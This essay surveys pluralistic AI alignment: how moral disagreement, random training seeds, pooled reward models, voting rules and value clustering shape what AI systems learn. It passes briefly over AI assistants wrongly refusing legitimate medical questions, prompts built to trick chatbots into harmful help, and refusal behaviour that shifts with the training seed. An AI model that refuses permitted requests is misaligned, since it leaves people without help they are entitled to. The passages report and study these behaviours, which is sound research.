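Forethought argues that if there is no moral truth, ethics has too many open details for separate people to settle them all in the same way. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of minds produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. These details could matter more as technology improves. Today, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With much more powerful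 technology, the first group might create lives of unchanging bliss with few preferences, which the second group might find almost worthless.

This argument matters most if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. Forethought assumes this here and defends it in another essay. If many futures would be almost equally good, people would need to agree only roughly. Forethought is more hopeful about a minority reaching the right values and bargaining with everyone else.

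### Would agreement show that the values are true?

Many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy. People today hold the values that this history produced, so they would probably see it as progress whether or not societies were converging on moral truth. Forethought lists other possible causes. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, because liberal countries happened to become powerful, or because trade and the risk of war rewarded conformity. In a similar case, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

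Agreement between people who have influenced each other is weak evidence of truth, and so is agreement between AI models trained on the same text. Forethought asks how different two beings could be and still come to agree, and considers three possibilities: almost no beings with different preferences would converge, humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, or many humans, aliens and AIs would all converge.

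Forethought finds the middle option less plausible than the other two, though many people believe it. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle every detail, so whatever could bring humans to the same precise values would probably work on other minds too. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for other views, or anyone who has a good experience might be able to tell that it is good.

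Even agreement among humans, aliens and AIs could have a cause other than truth. Almost any beings that live together benefit from keeping promises and avoiding wars, so they might all come to value these things whether or not there are moral facts. Agreement about how to treat chickens, which can't bargain or retaliate, would be harder to explain this way.

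## What does lasting divergence mean for serving people who disagree?

People may never agree on how to treat chickens, but AI systems still have to answer their questions about it. Two systems may answer differently because the people they learned from disagree, and a developer should usually keep that difference. The systems may also differ only because of an accident of training, such as the random seed. That difference represents nobody's views, so the developer should try to remove it.

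### Splitting disagreement into its sources

Suppose a developer trains four models to say whether they approve of free public transport. Two learn from people in City A and two from people in City B. The two models for each city differ only in their random seed. The table shows each model's probability of approving.

| | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
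| City B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The overall average is 0.60, and the variance around it is 0.0415. Each city's average differs from the overall average by 0.20, so the variance between cities is 0.20² = 0.04. Each model differs from its city's average by 0.02 in City A and 0.05 in City B, so the variance between seeds is (0.02² + 0.05²)/2 = 0.00145. About 97% of the variance is therefore between cities and 3% between seeds.

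To address the 97%, the developer has to decide whom the system should serve and how. More ratings from the same people wouldn't remove it, nor should they. The developer should still check where it comes from, since one city's raters may have had different instructions or believed something false about the cost. The 3% is an engineering problem that the developer can reduce by averaging several runs or using a more stable training method.

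With only one run per city, the developer might have seen 0.82 and 0.35, a gap of 47 points, or 0.78 and 0.45, a gap of 33. The data would not show how much of the gap came from the cities, because the city and the seed changed together. Two cities that agreed perfectly could produce the same numbers if the training method were unstable enough. Even two seeds per city give only a rough estimate of the variance between seeds, but here the 40-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

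The split can be very different on another question. If two populations would average 0.48 and 0.52, the variance between them would be only 0.0004. If results also varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.076, as in the least stable of the partisan training runs by Liu and colleagues, seeds would add 0.0058, or 94% of the total. We could then infer almost nothing about the two populations from a difference between two models.

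Noise in the test also makes models' answers vary. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates out this noise by asking each model the same cultural question with ten sampling seeds and then with thirty different wordings. It treats the remaining spread between models' average answers as the cultural signal. But it tests only one finished version of each model, so that spread also includes any differences caused by chance during training.

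### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, without imposing one set on all. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three versions of it:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it.
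- A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a country.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

To serve people who disagree about free public transport, a model could explain the main views for and against it, or argue as a bus driver or a taxpayer on request. It could also match public opinion, so that if 60% of the country approves, it expresses approval in 60% of its answers. All three approaches require value learning to converge on some things and differ on others.

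| Aim | What separately trained systems should agree on | What should stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | Which answers belong in the range | The answers within it |
| Steerable | What each perspective implies | Answers from different perspectives |
| Matching a population | How common each answer is in that population | Individual answers, and the shares in different populations |

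None of these aims gives a reason to accept models trained from two different seeds treating the same population differently. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each aim also has difficulties. Listing a fringe view next to a well-supported one can create a false balance, though a model could reduce this by stating how much support each has. Steering a model towards a broad group can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

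Standard training seems to have made models worse at the third aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A Gemma model's answers were 0.36 from Americans' answers before training on instructions and feedback, and 0.52 afterwards. Japanese people's answers were 0.26 from Americans', half the trained model's distance. Other models showed the same pattern, with one exception on a personality test. But these are small or old models, and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

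*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that success at one aim is not evidence of success at another. A model may change its answer when told to respond as a farmer and still be wrong about what farmers think. Surveys only estimate how views are distributed in a population. If 60% of 1,000 people surveyed approve of a policy, the usual margin of error is about 3 points, so models that approve 58% and 62% of the time could both be accurate.

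A model can also have the wrong values without this showing in its accuracy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly on this measure reached the right decision about equally often.

### What one pooled reward does to disagreement

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model on them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, including who the rater is and what instructions they received. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a flexible enough standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, as in the voting rule of that name. An answer's Borda count is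 the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the others.

Suppose 100 raters consider what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims. Sixty would most prefer to report the colleague, then to talk to the colleague first, and least prefer to ignore the problem. The other 40 would rather talk than ignore it, and rather ignore it than report.

| Answer | Preferred to "report" | Preferred to "talk" | Preferred to "ignore" | Borda count |
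|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Talk | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Ignore | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model scores talking highest, although most raters prefer reporting. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages, talking scores 0.31 points higher than reporting, which implies that 58% of raters prefer talking. Only 40% do, and more data wouldn't correct the error, because one score per answer can't represent both groups.

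Talking may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. The usual complaint is that it favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse the result. Developers often replace each split vote with the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, and reporting comes first because it wins both of its comparisons.

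The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Without "ignore" as an option, reporting beats talking by 60 to 40. Two developers could therefore ask the same raters and get different values, just because one developer's base model sometimes produces "ignore" as an answer and the other's never does. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of the others. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but the developer still has to decide which answers count as close.

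Raters can also gain by lying. If 21 of the 60 who favour reporting falsely claim that talking is the worst option, talking's Borda count drops to 59.5% and reporting wins.

Pooling people's preferences can be especially bad for a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for US college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but the reward model is trained on comparisons that show only which answer each user prefers. Because 80% prefer answers without the grant, the chatbot stops mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average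 benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

If each rater makes only one comparison and the votes split evenly, people may be indifferent or may belong to two strongly opposed camps. Asking each rater for more information can help distinguish these cases. If everyone judged the same pair twice, indifferent people would repeat their first choice only half the time, while committed people would nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of rater.

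Another option is to train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers and attributed the rest to hidden context. With one version of their method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone and 53% for both together. The lower share for the combined ratings revealed the conflict without any information about which instructions each rater had followed.

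They then judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of the new method. That version was less accurate about helpfulness, at 66% instead of 68%. A wide range of scores doesn't show whether raters had different values, had different instructions or just made mistakes, so someone still has to look into the cause.

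### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

A developer who pools people's comparisons has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats disagreement as irreducible, so the aim is to combine preferences in a principled way rather than to find a single true one.

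Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to the Borda count, looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. In the expenses example, this model would always recommend reporting, and adding options that lose to reporting wouldn't change that. But the 40 raters who rank reporting last would have no influence on the answer. Nash learning mixes several answers only when no single answer beats all the others, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

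Nash learning's main advantage is its worst-case guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this by comparing the average benefit a method delivers with the best possible average. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, Nash learning achieves at least about 43% of the best possible average. No method that relies on one comparison per person has a better guarantee in general. According to Halpern and colleagues, when people rarely choose the worse answer, the worst case for standard reward training without a penalty is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

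An answer with a high average benefit can still be unfair. Suppose one answer gives everyone 2 points of benefit, while another gives half the people 3 points and the other half 1 point. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that range from maximising the average to considering only the person who does worst. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, developers can state such a goal explicitly and calculate the best model for it.

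Critics doubt that any voting rule is good enough. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that every fully general method of combining preferences violates some very weak requirements, and favors aligning AI with principles fixed in advance. Such violations can also happen in practice, as when a reward model with too few adjustable weights ranks one answer above another that every rater prefers. But the fact that every rule has some flaw doesn't make all rules equally bad. People also disagree about principles, so someone would still have to choose them.

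A more practical difficulty is that a language model can give endlessly many answers and most of its users never rate any, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates and voters. Halpern and colleagues stress that whatever rule the developer chooses, the model has to extend it to people and answers outside the data, and the rule can lose good properties in the process.

### Learning several sets of values

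A developer can also avoid a single score by learning separate values for different groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Their method learns one reward function per value, sorts people into groups with similar weights, and learns behaviour suited to each group.

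One test of the method used 15 simulated firefighters who balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The firefighters had five different sets of weights. In ten runs with the same starting data but different random seeds, the method sometimes found four groups and sometimes five. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups. Even so, the groups' values correctly predicted 97% of individual preferences in the first task and 91% in the second.

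Average accuracy can therefore be high even when some groups are missed. If 3% of people differ from everyone else on a third of all questions, merging them with the majority lowers average accuracy by only 1 percentage point. The number of groups also varied with the random seed, so chance could determine whether a small group's values are learned separately. Developers could check for this by repeating the grouping with different seeds and measuring accuracy for each person as well as on average.

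Other methods teach one model to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give the range of views, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with models trained for particular communities and needed another model to summarise their answers. The single model is simpler to run, but its training data and reward still determine which views it presents.

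### Is it worse for systems to be uniform or arbitrary?

If all the main AI systems shared one set of values, people whom those values served badly would have no alternative. But people would get different treatment for no good reason if the systems differed only by accident. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research on both problems. Decision-makers who share a scoring rule make the same mistakes about the same people, while separate models that are equally accurate overall can give opposite results for the same person.

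In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that uniformity is less harmful than many people think. They mainly discuss hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by the first employer may still be the best remaining candidate for the next. Discrimination may also be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

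This argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, and advice has no such limit. Suppose five AI assistants each wrongly refuse 20% of legitimate medical questions. If their mistakes are independent, only about 0.03% of the questions will be refused by all five. If they all refuse the same questions, trying another assistant won't help with any of that 20%.

Variety is less desirable when people ask for dangerous help. If five assistants each independently refuse 95% of dangerous requests, someone who tries all five has a 23% chance of getting help, compared with 5% if the assistants are identical. Systems should therefore be more uniform where everyone needs the same protection, and more varied where reasonable people want different things. Even then, variety is most useful if people can tell how the systems differ. When the differences come from random seeds, people can't choose between them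 in advance.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that uniformity wastes information. In their simulations, employers who made independent estimates of 1,000 people hired better candidates than employers who shared one estimate. Employers who shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan warn that real algorithms tend to make similar mistakes because they learn from overlapping data, which reduces the benefit of having many of them. They also worry that a shared system may never try unfamiliar options, much like the system that stopped giving short answers.

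### When averaging hides people

Averaging worked in the hiring simulations because all the employers were trying to estimate the same true quality for each candidate. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the general formula. If each estimate is a population's preference plus independent noise with variance τ², averaging N estimates reduces the noise variance to τ²/N and leaves the preference unchanged.

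Averaging several runs for City B would therefore reduce the noise. Judging from the two runs, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.07, which would fall to about 0.02 for the average of ten runs. Averaging helps less if the runs share errors. If half of the noise variance is common to all ten runs, averaging removes only 45% of the total variance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretraining run shared errors and so were not diverse enough.

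Averaging City A with City B gives 0.60, which matches neither. If City A has nine times as many raters, the weighted average is 0.76, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will always approve, so City B's view disappears. It is safer to average over seeds within each population first and then decide openly how to serve populations that differ.

Keeping the separate models as an ensemble preserves more information, because a developer can see where they disagree. But the ensemble can only show differences that its members learned. If ten reward models were trained on the same pooled comparisons from college applicants, all ten would learn to leave out the Pell Grant. Their agreement would look like certainty, even though one user in five badly needs to know about the grant.

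An ensemble like this measures the effect of random seeds, while the method that gives each answer a range of scores is meant to detect differences between raters. A developer needs both kinds of evidence. Training ensemble members on ratings from separate groups would also reveal the disagreement about the grant, but a simple majority vote among the members could hide it again.

### Should AI systems preserve harmful values?

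Some differences between people may not be worth keeping. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that pluralism can give harmful values a place in AI systems just because they are common. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. An AI system would have to accommodate such views to represent local opinion faithfully, and refusing to do so would mean overriding the majority.

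One proposal is a fixed floor for all AI systems. Systems should aim for competence, meaning advice that solves people's problems, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above this floor, they should adapt to local language and customs, and to real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give family duties against personal ambition. They shouldn't adapt to values that violate the floor. For example, a system shouldn't help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

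Pluralists can reply that they already accept limits. Sorensen and colleagues allow safety rules to exclude answers from the reasonable range, and say developers may want to stop users from steering a model towards hate speech. A system can also describe a view without recommending it. It could tell a parent that many people approve of smacking and explain the evidence that smacking harms children. The remaining dispute is about which values to exclude and who should decide.

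Kazeev and Phan think their floor avoids much of this dispute because each part can be tested independently of opinion. For example, a claim can be checked against the facts, whatever most people believe. They admit that relying on such tests reflects a particular tradition, but argue that AI developers have already accepted it in practice.

The floor doesn't settle some of Kazeev and Phan's own examples, though. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could recommend it without lying. Whether the advice is competent depends on the parents' goal. The evidence of harm counts against it if they want healthy children. But if they mainly want obedience, the floor can't settle the question without a further judgement about children's interests, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off. Their objection is a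 good reason to have limits, but developers will have to defend some of those limits on moral grounds.

Any such limits should hold in every training run, whichever population the system serves. But in Chang and colleagues' small models, changing only the pretraining seed altered which harmful requests the models refused, so a developer would need to test the limits again on each new model.
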